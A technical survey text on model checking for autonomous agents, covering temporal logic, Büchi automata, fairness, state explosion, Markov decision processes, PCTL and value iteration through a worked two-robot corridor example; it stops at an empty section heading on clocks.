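# Verifying what autonomous agents will do, can do and ought to do with temporal logic and automata

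## Agents, plans and uncertainty in a shared environment

Model checking is an automatic procedure for deciding whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a requirement. An engineer writes the requirement as a formula of temporal logic, a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and the procedure checks the formula against every behaviour the model allows. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis independently in France, founded the field in 1981. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recall in *Model Checking* that theorists received it coolly. Large hardware and software companies nonetheless adopted it to check circuits, communication protocols and device drivers.

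Researchers have since applied it to autonomous systems, which *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) defines as systems that decide for themselves what to do and when. The part that decides, such as a robot's control program or a car's driver, is an agent. Agents usually share their environment. Warehouse robots run out of battery in the middle of a task, and self-driving cars meet at busy intersections where pedestrians step out unexpectedly. In *Verified Multi-Robot Planning Under Uncertainty*, Faruq (2021) asks what guarantees anyone could give in such settings, such as whether other robots can take over the abandoned task, or whether a manufacturer can state that the probability of a collision between any two of its cars is below some threshold. No single agent controls the outcome or can fully predict it, so an answer requires a model of the whole environment,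 a plan for the agents and a precise requirement.

### States, facts and runs

The basic model is a transition system, which *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) defines as having six components: a set of states, a set of actions, a relation that lists which action can lead from which state to which, the initial states, a set of atomic propositions, and a function that assigns to each state the propositions true there. An atomic proposition is a statement whose truth does not depend on the truth of any other. "The light is green or red" is not atomic, because it joins two atomic propositions, "the light is green" and "the light is red".

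A simple example is a traffic light with two states, red and green, and one action that switches between them. Starting from red, the light can only go red, green, red, green, and so on forever. An infinite sequence of states that the model allows is called a run, or a history in the logic of agency. Runs are infinite because systems such as traffic lights and fleets of delivery robots keep operating, rather than computing an answer and stopping.

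Two such lights at a crossing, each with its own switching action, form a combined model with four states, one for each pair of colours. The switches are independent, so either light may change at any time, and the model has infinitely many runs where each light alone had one. Some of these runs pass through the state in which both lights are green. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues list "never both green" among the properties a designer would want, and the two lights can violate it after two moves. Each light works correctly by itself, and the violation arises only from their combination, which is the usual situation when several agents share a space.

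An action may also have several possible results from the same state. Transition systems use this to represent behaviour of the environment that no agent in the system controls. The transition relation lists every state that may come next.

### The corridor

A small constructed example can illustrate most of the ideas. Robots A and B start at opposite ends of a one-lane corridor. At each step, both robots choose simultaneously whether to go or wait. If both go, they crash. If only one goes, it gets through with probability 0.9; otherwise it slips and stays where it was. Once one robot is through, the other can pass without risk of a crash, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. The model has five states and starts in the one with neither robot through.

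| State | Choices | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Both waiting | Both wait | Both waiting |
| Both waiting | A goes, B waits | A through (0.9) or both waiting (0.1) |
| Both waiting | B goes, A waits | B through (0.9) or both waiting (0.1) |
| Both waiting | Both go | Crash |
| A through | B goes | Done (0.9) or A through (0.1) |
| A through | B waits | A through |
| B through | A goes | Done (0.9) or B through (0.1) |
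| B through | A waits | B through |
| Done (both through) | Any | Done |
| Crash | Any | Crash |

The last two states are final. Once the system reaches one of them, it stays there, which keeps every run infinite. The states need only three facts as labels: A is through, B is through, and the robots have crashed. None holds at the start, and the first two both hold in "done".

One run goes from "both waiting" to "A through" to "done". Another stays at "both waiting" forever, perhaps because each robot keeps waiting for the other or because A keeps trying to move and slipping. The run to the crash takes a single step.

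### Fixed sequences and rules

In classical planning, a plan is a sequence of actions that the planner fixes before the agent acts. This works well when every action has one outcome, and it can sometimes work when actions have several possible outcomes. In *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, Cimatti and Roveri (2000) looked for fixed sequences that reach the goal no matter which outcomes occur.

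The corridor has no such sequence. If A goes while B waits, and then B goes while A waits, both get through with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Repeating the attempts raises this probability, but never to 1. With *k* attempts for A followed by *k* for B, it is (1 − 0.1^*k*)², or 0.9801 when *k* = 2. Overlapping the attempts is worse because the robots can crash. If A goes at both the first and second steps, in case it slipped the first time, and B goes at the second, they crash whenever A did slip, which happens one time in ten.

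The robots need a rule that responds to events. A goes until it is through, while B waits for A to get through and then goes until it is through too. No run under this rule contains a crash, and both robots get through with probability 1. The model still contains runs on which a robot slips forever, but their total probability is zero.

Whether those runs count against the plan depends on what causes the slips. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) describes two standards that planners use. A strong solution never revisits a state, so it must reach the goal. A strong cyclic solution may repeat states, provided that every state it can reach still has a path to the goal. Finding a strong solution amounts to winning against an adversary, and finding a strong cyclic one amounts to winning against nature. The corridor rule is only strong cyclic, which is good enough if the slips come from a wet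 floor but not if someone can tip the floor at will. Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso's *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking* gave an automatic procedure that finds strong plans, with conditionals and iterations, whenever they exist.

Usage varies across the literature, but "plan" can serve as the general word for anything that specifies what an agent does in each situation. "Policy" is the usual word in a Markov decision process, a transition system in which an agent chooses actions whose outcomes are random, with known probabilities. "Strategy" is used for models in which other agents also choose. Any of these may depend on the present state alone, as the corridor rule does, or also on memory of what came before.

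### Four sources of uncertainty

The corridor rule governs both robots, and both can see everything. These conditions often don't hold for real plans, and relaxing them introduces several kinds of uncertainty, each of which requires a different model.

Chance is the most familiar kind of uncertainty. The same car, given the same force twice, will not reach exactly the same speed, because of many small effects that nobody can measure well enough. The slip in the corridor is another example. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, call this aleatoric uncertainty, and the probabilities of a Markov decision process represent it directly.

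If A's designer does not also program B, there may be no sensible probability that B will go. B may be cooperative, indifferent or even hostile. If both agents follow the rule "go unless you are through", they crash at once, and if both follow "wait until the other is through", they wait forever, so nobody can judge A's plan without some assumption about B's. Outcomes can also depend on both chance and the agents' choices. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two companies on one river, each of which either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated. If both treat it, the water quality rises, and if both discharge it untreated, the quality falls. If only one treats it and the quality is normal, the quality rises or falls with probability one half each. A company therefore cannot determine the water quality just by always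 treating its own wastewater.

Different states can look the same to an agent with limited observation. If A cannot see the far end of the corridor, it cannot tell "both waiting" from "B through", and a rule without memory has to prescribe the same choice in both. Going is harmless in one state and may be fatal in the other. The agent can keep a running estimate of the state and update it with each observation, but finding the best policy is then much harder. Badings and colleagues report that a policy with the highest probability of reaching a target state can be computed in polynomial time when the agent sees the whole state. With partial observation the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm solves it in every case.

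The model itself may also be uncertain. The figure of 0.9 comes from measurement, and the true value may be 0.85 or 0.93. Badings and colleagues give the example of a car whose mass lies somewhere between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. The mass is fixed, but without further information there is no reason to prefer one distribution over that range to another. They call this epistemic uncertainty, and unlike chance, it shrinks with more data. Ten thousand more trials in the corridor would not change how often the robots slip, but they would narrow the range of estimates for it. The modeller may also not know which moves are possible. For example, a robot that slips might sometimes get stuck halfway, a state that the table doesn't include.

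Treating one source of uncertainty as another can make a risk look smaller than it is. If we model B as choosing "go" at random one time in a hundred, A has a one per cent chance of crashing on its first attempt. But if B's program always chooses "go", the crash is certain. This is one reason to sometimes leave probabilities out of a model. *Acting with Nondeterministic Models* (Nau, 2025) notes that the probabilities may not be available, and that for safety one may want a policy that works for all possible outcomes, however unlikely.

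Software for the first three sources is well established. In *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021) survey how the model checkers PRISM and PRISM-games handle chance, partial observation and competing or cooperating agents. Work on all four sources together is much newer. Berthon and colleagues combine them in a single model whose transition probabilities may deviate within set bounds. To their knowledge, no earlier work on what groups of agents can achieve in such systems had dropped the assumption that the probabilities are exact. Their results concern how hard the problem is in principle, and they think it is too early for a reasonable implementation of robust methods for several agents.

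### Why tests are not enough

Testing a plan can miss a fault that appears only under a particular set of conditions, because the test has to happen to produce them. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe such a fault in an autonomous vehicle. One component planned the path. A second braked hard if the vehicle strayed from the path and came too close to an obstacle. A third limited how fast the steering could turn at low speed, to protect the mechanism. Each was simple to build. But on a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, starting from low speed, the vehicle could not steer sharply enough and drifted towards the barrier, so the second component braked. At the lower speed the steering limit became even stricter, and the vehicle could get stuck at the corner, stuttering in the middle of an intersection. The cause was an unlucky choice of parameters for the shape of the planned paths.

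The corridor example shows how easily testing can miss a rare fault. Suppose B now has a timeout and goes after four steps even if A is not through. A still goes at every step until it is through. The robots then crash if A slips four times in a row, which has probability 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand. A thousand independent test runs would miss the fault with probability 0.9999^1000, about 90 per cent. Katoen's *Introduction to Model Checking* repeats the standard warning that testing can show the presence of errors but not their absence.

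A model checker performs what Clarke and colleagues call "an intelligent exhaustive search of the state space" instead of sampling runs, so it finds a run no matter how rare it is. For the robots with the timeout, the checker would pair each state with B's count of elapsed steps and return the counterexample in which both robots wait five times and then crash. Full coverage is possible because there are only finitely many states, even though there are infinitely many runs.

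Checking every state becomes harder as a system grows, because each added component multiplies the number of states. Ten robots with five positions each already have nearly ten million combinations. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues also state explicitly that provable guarantees apply to the model and not to the actual system, so a proof over the five states does not apply to a corridor where robots can get stuck halfway.

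### Will, can, sees to it, ought

"The robots never crash" is a statement about what will happen. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) uses the example of a car changing lanes to distinguish four other kinds of statement about agents.

The car *will* eventually change lanes if every run contains a lane change, even if the car does nothing to cause it and just skids on a slippery patch. The car *can* change lanes if it has the ability, even if it never uses it. The car *sees to it that* it changes lanes if it takes an action that guarantees the change, whatever else happens. If the car *ought* to change lanes, it may still fail to, by choice or because it is unable.

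What an agent will do, what it can do and what it ought to do are three different claims. Ordinary temporal logic handles the first. A logic for obligation must allow for agents breaking their obligations, so "ought" can't mean "always". Whatever is always true is true now, so on that reading every obligation would already be met.

The corridor example also separates the four notions. Under the rule that lets A go first, A will get through with probability 1. Without any agreement from B, A can avoid a crash by waiting until B is through. A cannot guarantee its own passage, because B may never move, and if A goes while B is still waiting, B may go at the same moment. By waiting now, A sees to it that no crash happens at this step. Even when A goes and gets through, it does not see to it that it gets through, because it might have slipped. If A has orders to give way, it ought to wait, and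 this remains true even at a step where it goes.

The topics are ordered by what each kind of statement requires. Statements about what agents will do need only runs, so temporal logic and automata come first, followed by probability and deadlines. Statements about what an agent can do also involve the other agents' choices. Statements about what an agent ought to do are the hardest. The first question is whether temporal logic can express them at all. Next come rules that classify behaviour as compliant or violating, and then a theory that derives what an agent ought to do from what its best actions would ensure. The remaining topics are the programs that choose between plans, the explanation of what agents did, and the fit between model and world.

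## Checking what a plan will do: temporal logic and automata

A claim about what a plan will do is a claim about every run the plan allows. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed a language for such claims. Earlier work on correctness mostly treated a program as a function that takes an input and delivers an output. Pnueli objected that this ignored operating systems, for which halting is abnormal. He borrowed the operators "eventually" and "always" from tense logic, which deals with statements about the past and the future. His definition of a system also covered programs that drive robots, although all his examples were ordinary software.

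### Formulas about a single run

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from atomic propositions using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and temporal operators. A formula is true or false at a position on a run. Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, gives truth conditions that amount to the following, for position *i* of a run *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, ….

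| Formula | True at position *i* if |
|---|---|
| *p* (an atomic proposition) | *p* is among the labels of *s*ᵢ |
| X φ ("next") | φ is true at position *i* + 1 |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ is true at some position *j* ≥ *i*, and φ is true at every position from *i* up to, but not including, *j* |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ is true at some position *j* ≥ *i* |
| G φ ("always") | φ is true at every position *j* ≥ *i* |

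X and U are the only basic temporal operators. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ, because φ always holds exactly when its negation never does. A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. The present counts as part of the future, so F φ is true if φ is true now.

One corridor run goes from "both waiting" to "A through" to "done" and stays there. If *done* stands for "A is through and B is through", this run satisfies X (A through), F done and G ¬crash. It also satisfies ¬(B through) U (A through), which means that A gets through and B does not get through before A does. Operators can nest, as in GF φ, which means that φ holds infinitely often, and FG φ, which means that φ holds at every step from some point on. Vardi gives a longer example, G(request → (request U grant)), which requires every request to stay in force until the system grants it.

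A model satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do, so it can fail both a formula and its negation. If the two robots may choose freely, the corridor satisfies neither F done nor ¬F done, since some runs reach "done" and others don't.

### Never and eventually

A safety requirement, such as G ¬crash, rules something out. Any run that violates it does so at a definite step, and nothing later can repair the violation. A liveness requirement, such as F done, is met only if something eventually happens. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) defines it as a requirement that every finite sequence of labels can be extended to satisfy. So no finite stretch of behaviour violates F done, since a robot that has slipped a thousand times may still get through on the next attempt.

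A single recorded test can show that a safety requirement was violated, but no recording, however long, can do this for a liveness requirement. Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. For example, ten recorded steps without success show that "done within ten steps" was violated.

Plans usually need both safety and liveness requirements, since two robots that wait forever satisfy G ¬crash. *Defining liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) showed that every requirement on runs is the intersection of a safety requirement and a liveness requirement. For example, the formula ¬(B through) U (A through) splits into "B never gets through before A" and "A eventually gets through".

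### What remains possible

Suppose the robots' owner accepts that slips may delay them, but wants to know that they never reach a position from which they cannot finish. This requirement concerns which runs are still possible from each state. As Emerson and Lei point out in *Modalities for Model Checking*, an LTL specification implicitly begins with "for all possible futures". LTL has no operator for "for some". The logic CTL\*, which Emerson and Halpern defined in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, can express both because it allows A ("on all runs") or E ("on some run") in front of any linear-time formula.

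The owner's requirement is then AG EF done, which means that from every state on every run, some run reaches "done". The plan "A goes until it is through, then B goes until it is through" satisfies it. In planning, AG EF done is the condition for a strong cyclic solution.

No LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF done. If one were, it would hold on every run of the original corridor, because AG EF done holds there. In a second corridor, so slippery that A never gets through, the only run under the plan stays at "both waiting" forever. That run also exists in the original corridor, so the formula would hold in the slippery corridor too. But AG EF done fails there, because no run ever reaches done.

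### An automaton for the violations

To check an LTL requirement, a model checker searches for a run that violates it. The standard method goes back to Vardi and Wolper (1986), *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification*. It relies on the fact that any LTL formula can be translated into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs satisfying the formula. The checker negates the requirement, builds the automaton for the negation, and searches the model for a run that this automaton accepts.

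An ordinary finite automaton accepts a word if it is in an accepting state when the word ends, but the runs to be checked here are infinite. A Büchi automaton instead accepts a run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Vardi pictures a green light that comes on whenever the automaton is in an accepting state, so the automaton accepts if the light comes on infinitely many times.

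The two requirements on the corridor need only tiny automata. At each step, each automaton reads the labels of the model's current state and updates its own state accordingly.

| Requirement | Negation | Automaton state | Label read | Next automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬crash | F crash | *q*₀ (initial) | no crash | *q*₀ |
| | | *q*₀ | crash | *q*₁ |
| | | *q*₁ (accepting) | any | *q*₁ |
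| F done | G ¬done | *r*₀ (initial, accepting) | not done | *r*₀ |
| | | *r*₀ | done | no move |

The automaton for F crash stays in *q*₀ until a crash occurs, then moves to an accepting state and remains there. The automaton for G ¬done starts in an accepting state and stays there until the robots are done. It then has no transition to take, so it does not accept.

For longer formulas, the construction uses the rule that φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ U ψ is true at the next step. The automaton's states record which parts of the formula the rest of the run must satisfy. The rule alone would let φ U ψ count as true on a run where ψ never becomes true, and the choice of accepting states prevents this.

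Negating the formula adds one symbol, while building the automaton for the requirement and then complementing it would take far more computation. Swapping accepting and non-accepting states complements a deterministic automaton on finite words, but it fails here because a run can pass through both kinds of state infinitely often.

### The product and the search

The plan restricts the model before the check begins. Under the plan "A goes until through, then B goes until through", only three of the five states can occur. "Both waiting" leads to itself or to "A through", "A through" leads to itself or to "done", and "done" leads only to itself. Every outcome with a probability above zero counts as a possible move, however likely it is.

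The checker then runs the model and the automaton in step, as a single system called the product. Each state of the product is a pair of a model state and an automaton state. The product can move from (*s*, *q*) to (*s*′, *q*′) if the model can move from *s* to *s*′ and the automaton can move from *q* to *q*′ on reading the labels of *s*. A pair is accepting if its automaton state is accepting. An infinite path that visits accepting pairs infinitely often corresponds to a run of the model that violates the requirement.

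Such a path exists exactly when the product has a reachable accepting cycle, meaning an accepting pair that can be reached from the start and again from itself. There are finitely many pairs, so a path that visits accepting pairs infinitely often must visit one of them twice, and the part between those visits is a cycle. Conversely, repeating the cycle forever gives an infinite path that violates the requirement. Depth-first search finds such a cycle, or shows that none exists, in time proportional to the size of the product. If there is a cycle, the search also describes the infinite counterexample finitely, as a path to the cycle followed by the cycle itself.

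For G ¬crash, the reachable pairs are (both waiting, *q*₀), (A through, *q*₀) and (done, *q*₀). The automaton never reads "crash", so it never enters *q*₁. No accepting pair is reachable, so the requirement holds.

For F done, every pair is accepting, so any cycle gives a counterexample. The pair (both waiting, *r*₀) has a move to itself when A slips. F done therefore fails, and the checker returns the run in which A slips forever. Depending on the search order, it might instead return the run in which A gets through and B slips forever.

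Fisher and Dennis, in *Verifiable Autonomy*, use an automaton of the same shape to check F (*x* = 2) on a program that picks a number *x* from 1 to 4 and then steps towards 2. The search finds no cycle, because even the run that starts at 4 reaches 2 after two steps. The corridor plan, by contrast, can repeat a state before reaching its goal.

The plan "both go at once" fails more visibly. Its only run starts at "both waiting" and then stays at "crash". The product moves from (both waiting, *q*₀) to (crash, *q*₀) to (crash, *q*₁), an accepting state that loops back to itself. An engineer can ignore the loop here because the model's first move already refutes the plan. A counterexample to a liveness requirement does need its loop, which shows that the goal is never reached.

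### Fairness

The counterexample to F done is a valid run of the model, but many engineers would not blame the plan for it. Pnueli met a similar difficulty with processors that take turns. A program may fail to make progress because the scheduler never selects it, so he counted only fair runs, on which no processor that can take a step waits forever.

A fairness assumption for the corridor concerns slips instead of turns. Let "A tries" label the states in which A goes while B is either waiting or already through, and let "B tries" be defined in the same way. The assumption for A is

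GF (A tries) → F (A through),

with a matching formula for B. If a robot tries infinitely often, it eventually gets through. The checker can now test whether the two assumptions together imply F done. It builds the automaton for runs that satisfy both assumptions and never reach "done". The run on which A slips forever violates the assumption for A, and the run on which B slips forever violates the assumption for B. No counterexample is left, so under these assumptions the plan satisfies F done.

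The assumptions do not rule out every failure. If each robot waits for the other to get through, neither ever tries. Both assumptions then hold trivially, so the checker still returns the run on which the robots wait forever.

But carelessly worded fairness assumptions can hide a real fault. Suppose they covered every "go", including those after a crash. Two robots that collide and keep choosing "go" would never get through, so their run would count as unfair. A checker that considers only fair runs would discard it and report that "both go at once" never crashes.

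Even a well-worded assumption is reasonable only for a wet floor, and not for one that someone can tip at will.

Fairness formulas also show why Büchi automata sometimes need a choice of moves. The assumption for A holds if A eventually stops trying forever, but no finite part of a run is enough to establish that A has stopped. Vardi's automaton for FG *p* has two states. It can always stay in its initial state, which is not accepting. When it reads *p*, it can instead move to an accepting state, where it gets stuck if *p* later fails. It accepts a run if at least one sequence of moves takes it to the accepting state and keeps it there forever.

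No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the runs that satisfy FG *p*. Suppose one did. If *p* keeps holding, the automaton must eventually reach an accepting state, because a run on which *p* holds from some point on satisfies FG *p*. We can therefore build a run on which *p* holds until the automaton reaches an accepting state, then fails for one step, and repeat this pattern forever. The automaton reaches accepting states infinitely often, so it accepts a run on which *p* fails infinitely often, which violates FG *p*.

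### The cost of a check

The automaton for a formula of length |φ| can have up to 2^O(|φ|) states, where O(|φ|) means at most a fixed multiple of the length. Pairing these states with those of a model of size |M| gives a running time of O(|M| · 2^O(|φ|)). This bound is linear in the size of the model but exponential in the length of the formula, so adding a few operators to the formula may increase it far more than doubling the model would.

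This construction needs only one exponential, a considerable improvement on an obvious alternative. In an appendix to his 1977 paper, Pnueli had proposed testing whether the language of a system's automaton lies inside the language of the formula. He built the formula's language one operator at a time, taking a complement for every negation. Vardi explains that a translation of this type may require a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height has no fixed limit.

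Some exponential growth is probably unavoidable. For a fixed model, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the length of the formula, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of these problems. Vardi considers the bound reasonable because requirements are usually short. For example, G ¬crash stays the same length however large the warehouse is.

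Restricting the language makes checking faster. CTL is the part of CTL\* in which every temporal operator has its own A or E directly in front of it, as in AG EF done. Checking a CTL formula takes time linear in the size of both the model and the formula. But CTL cannot express some important requirements, including strong fairness (whatever is possible infinitely often also happens infinitely often).

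### Several agents in one model

A running time linear in the size of the model is less reassuring when the model describes several agents. Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, describe a common way to combine agents in one model. Each agent, like the environment, has a set of local states and a protocol that lists the actions it may take in each state. A global state is a tuple with one local state for each agent and one for the environment. At each step, the agents and the environment act together, and their joint action determines the next global state.

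In the corridor, each robot is either through or not, and the environment records whether a crash has happened. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, of which the model uses five. A plan restricts the protocols, for example by allowing B only the action "wait" until A is through.

Other models let one agent move at a time. In Pnueli's model of concurrent programs, a scheduler picks a processor, which completes one statement before the scheduler picks again. The modeller must then decide what counts as an indivisible step. If crossing the corridor were one step, the robots could never be inside together and the model would contain no crash. Splitting the crossing into "enter" and "leave" makes the crash possible again. Pnueli likewise notes that a statement that reads a variable and then writes it has to be modelled as two steps if interference between the read and the write is a concern.

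Whichever way agents move, each added agent multiplies the number of joint positions. Five robots on 100 cells have up to 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ joint positions, and listing them at five bytes each takes 50 gigabytes. Forbidding two robots to share a cell removes only about a tenth of them. If each robot can stay put or move in one of four directions, a joint position can have up to 5⁵ = 3,125 joint moves. Taking the product with the automaton multiplies the number of states again. This growth is called state explosion.

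Fisher and Dennis describe how building the product on the fly can save memory. The checker moves the automaton along as it explores the system's paths, and creates each pair only when it reaches it. If it finds a violation early, it never builds the rest, but if the requirement holds, it still has to visit every reachable pair.

Other methods reduce the number of states to visit. Partial-order reduction skips redundant states, such as those that arise only because two independent moves can happen in either order. Symmetry reduction helps with similar agents. If the five robots are interchangeable and the requirement treats them alike, only the number of robots in each cell matters, so the 10¹⁰ positions reduce to about 92 million. Abstraction drops details that do not affect the requirement.

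A proof can also avoid enumeration. To show that a requirement always holds, it is enough to find a property that is true at the start, that every move preserves, and that implies the requirement. For the corridor plan, "no crash, and B is not through unless A is" meets these conditions. Pnueli repeats the argument that such short proofs should exist because a programmer who believes a program is correct cannot have considered exponentially many cases, and must have had a few reasons. Finding the right property usually takes human insight, which model checking was meant to make unnecessary.

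### Handling sets of states at once

Symbolic model checking keeps the search automatic but works with sets of states. It encodes each state as a string of bits and represents a set of states by a Boolean formula that is true for exactly the strings in the set. A binary decision diagram stores this formula as a graph of yes-or-no tests on the bits, in which identical parts appear only once. The graph's size depends more on how regular the set is than on how many states it contains. With seven bits for each robot's cell, a single test on one bit can pick out all 6.4 billion joint positions in which the first robot is in cells 0 to 63.

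To find the reachable states, the checker starts with the set of initial states, adds all their successors in one operation, and repeats this step until no new states appear. For the corridor plan, the set grows from {both waiting} to {both waiting, A through} to {both waiting, A through, done} and then stops. The final set does not contain "crash", so G ¬crash holds.

A similar calculation checks F done by removing states instead of adding them. The checker starts with all states where the robots are not done and repeatedly removes any state that has no successor left in the set. The remaining states are those from which some run avoids "done" forever. Under the corridor plan, "both waiting" remains because A can slip there, so F done fails.

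These methods can handle far more states than could be listed individually. Lomuscio and Penczek report checks on a model with about 10³⁶ states, in which eight people follow a protocol to find out whether one of them paid for dinner, without learning which one. However, a decision diagram for an irregular set can still grow exponentially with the number of bits, so the number of states is not a reliable guide to difficulty.

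*ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) encodes both a model of several agents and an automaton for the requirement as decision diagrams, then builds their product symbolically. In its tests on synthetic benchmarks and a cybersecurity scenario, this significantly outperformed a version that lists states one by one.

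## Probability, deadlines and the construction of plans

The plan "A goes until it is through, then B goes until it is through" fails the requirement F done, because a robot may slip forever. A fairness assumption rules out that run but does not show how long the robots are likely to take. An owner who promises deliveries will want to know how often both robots are through after three steps. That depends on the slip probabilities in the corridor example, which ordinary model checking ignores.

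### Markov decision processes and PCTL

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a transition system in which each action *a* available in a state *s* has a probability distribution over next states. δ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that taking *a* in *s* leads to *s*′. The constructed corridor is an MDP if one designer programs both robots. The pair then counts as a single agent, and an action is a joint choice such as "A goes, B waits".

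A policy determines which actions the agent chooses, which the model leaves open. Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, so every requirement φ has a definite probability. The maximum probability Pmax(φ) is the highest that any policy can achieve, and the minimum Pmin(φ) is the lowest, so Pmin(φ) = 1 − Pmax(¬φ). In the corridor example, the maximum probability of F done is 1, and the minimum is 0 because the robots may wait forever.

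The logic PCTL states bounds on such probabilities. It replaces "on all runs" and "on some run" with an operator P that carries a number. For example, P≥0.97 [F^≤3 done] means that both robots are through within three steps with probability at least 0.97. In an MDP this must hold under every policy, so the checker compares a lower bound with the minimum probability and an upper bound with the maximum. Operators can nest, as in

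P≥1 [G (A through → P≥0.99 [F^≤2 done])],

which says that whenever A is through, B follows within two steps with probability at least 0.99. The corridor plan satisfies this formula, because B fails twice in a row with probability 0.01.

Let *x* be the probability that the plan ever reaches "done" from "both waiting", and *y* the probability that it does so from "A through". Then *y* = 0.9 + 0.1*y* and *x* = 0.9*y* + 0.1*x*, so both equal 1 and P≥1 [F done] holds. F done still fails because some runs never reach "done", but the total probability of those runs is zero.

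Deadlines lower the probability of success. To finish within two steps, both robots must succeed on their first attempt, which has probability 0.9² = 0.81. To finish within three steps, at least two of three attempts must succeed, which has probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

The robots eventually finish with probability 1 at any success rate above zero. But if the rate falls from 0.9 to 0.85, the probability of finishing within three steps drops to 0.939, below the bound of 0.97.

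### From checking a plan to constructing one

A model checker can also construct plans. The simplest way is to have it check that the goal is unreachable. If the goal is reachable, the counterexample is a run that reaches it, and the actions along that run form a plan. This works well when every action has a single outcome. In the corridor, a check of G ¬done would return "A goes, then B goes", a fixed sequence that fails if either robot slips. When the model includes chance, the task is to compute a policy that achieves the maximum probability of reaching the goal. Computing a plan from a requirement is called synthesis.

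The right action may depend on what has already happened. Faruq's example formula F (*v*₅ ∧ F *v*₄) requires a robot to visit location *v*₅ and then *v*₄. At any other location, the robot has to know whether it has already been to *v*₅. A three-state automaton keeps track of this. It stays in state 0 until the robot reaches *v*₅, then in state 1 until the robot reaches *v*₄, and then enters state 2, which is accepting.

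The checker combines the MDP with this automaton in a product, much as it does for an ordinary transition system. If the agent takes action *a* in the pair (*s*, *q*), the product moves to (*s*′, *q*′) with probability δ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), where *q*′ is the state the automaton enters on reading the labels of *s*. The agent meets the requirement exactly when it reaches an accepting pair. The policy can base each choice on the current pair alone, because the automaton's state serves as its memory.

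The automaton has to be deterministic. A Büchi automaton for FG *p* must guess when *p* has started to hold forever. Guessing is harmless when the checker is searching for a single bad run, because it can search for one on which the guess is right. But a policy's choices cannot depend on random outcomes that haven't happened yet, such as whether a robot will slip, so a guess that depends on them would give the wrong probability.

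The size of a deterministic automaton may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. If every run that satisfies the formula does so at some definite step, as with F (*v*₅ ∧ F *v*₄), a deterministic finite automaton is enough. For other formulas, checkers can use a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has a list of pairs of state sets. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. The checker then finds the parts of the product where a policy can stay forever and meet this condition, and maximises the probability of reaching one of them.

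### Value iteration

The standard way to compute a maximum probability is value iteration. It starts with *V*₀(*s*) = 1 for accepting states and 0 for all others. Accepting states keep the value 1, and for every other state each round computes

*V*ₙ₊₁(*s*) = maxₐ Σ δ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · *V*ₙ(*s*′),

where the sum runs over all next states *s*′. The result *V*ₙ(*s*) is the highest probability of reaching an accepting state from *s* within *n* steps. The action that gives the maximum is the best one to take with that many steps left.

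Now suppose B belongs to another company and is unpredictable. While waiting, B goes with probability 0.2 at each step, and A's goal is to get through by a deadline. We now model B's behaviour as chance, so A is the only agent. This model suits a vehicle that ignores A, but a strategic opponent needs a different one.

If A goes while both are waiting, they crash with probability 0.2. Otherwise A gets through with probability 0.9 or slips and can try again. If A waits, B gets through with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and A can then pass without risk. Value iteration gives these probabilities that A gets through in time, assuming that it chooses optimally after the first step:

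| Steps left | A goes now | A waits now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7200 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7776 | 0.7524 |
| 3 | 0.7822 | 0.8158 |
| 4 | 0.7853 | 0.8488 |
| No deadline | 0.8000 | 1 |

With two steps left, going gives 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.72) = 0.7776 and waiting gives 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.72 = 0.7524, so A should go. With three steps left, it should wait. The corridor, B's behaviour and the danger of a crash are the same in both cases, so the deadline alone makes the riskier move optimal. Without a deadline, A can wait for B to get through and then pass with probability 1.

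The policy for two steps crashes with probability 0.216. Value iteration produces this policy because the requirement is only that A get through in time, so a crash counts as no worse than a late arrival.

*Formal Methods for Scalable Synthesis and Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Gu, 2022) shows a similar effect in a road example. A vehicle can take a route that always lasts 15 time units, or one past a pedestrian crossing that lasts 10 units with probability 0.4 and 18 with probability 0.6. The second route is slightly faster on average, at 14.8 units. If the deadline is 12, only the second route can meet it. If the deadline is 16, the first route is certain to meet it and the second will probably miss it.

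Without a deadline, value iteration needs a stopping rule. Faruq stops once no value changes by more than a chosen tolerance. But a small change does not imply a small error. In the corridor with the unpredictable B, the value rises by only 0.027 between four and five steps, to 0.876, while the limit is 1. A checker can get a certified answer by also computing values that approach the limit from above. It must first merge states between which a policy could circle forever.

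### Clocks and the quarry

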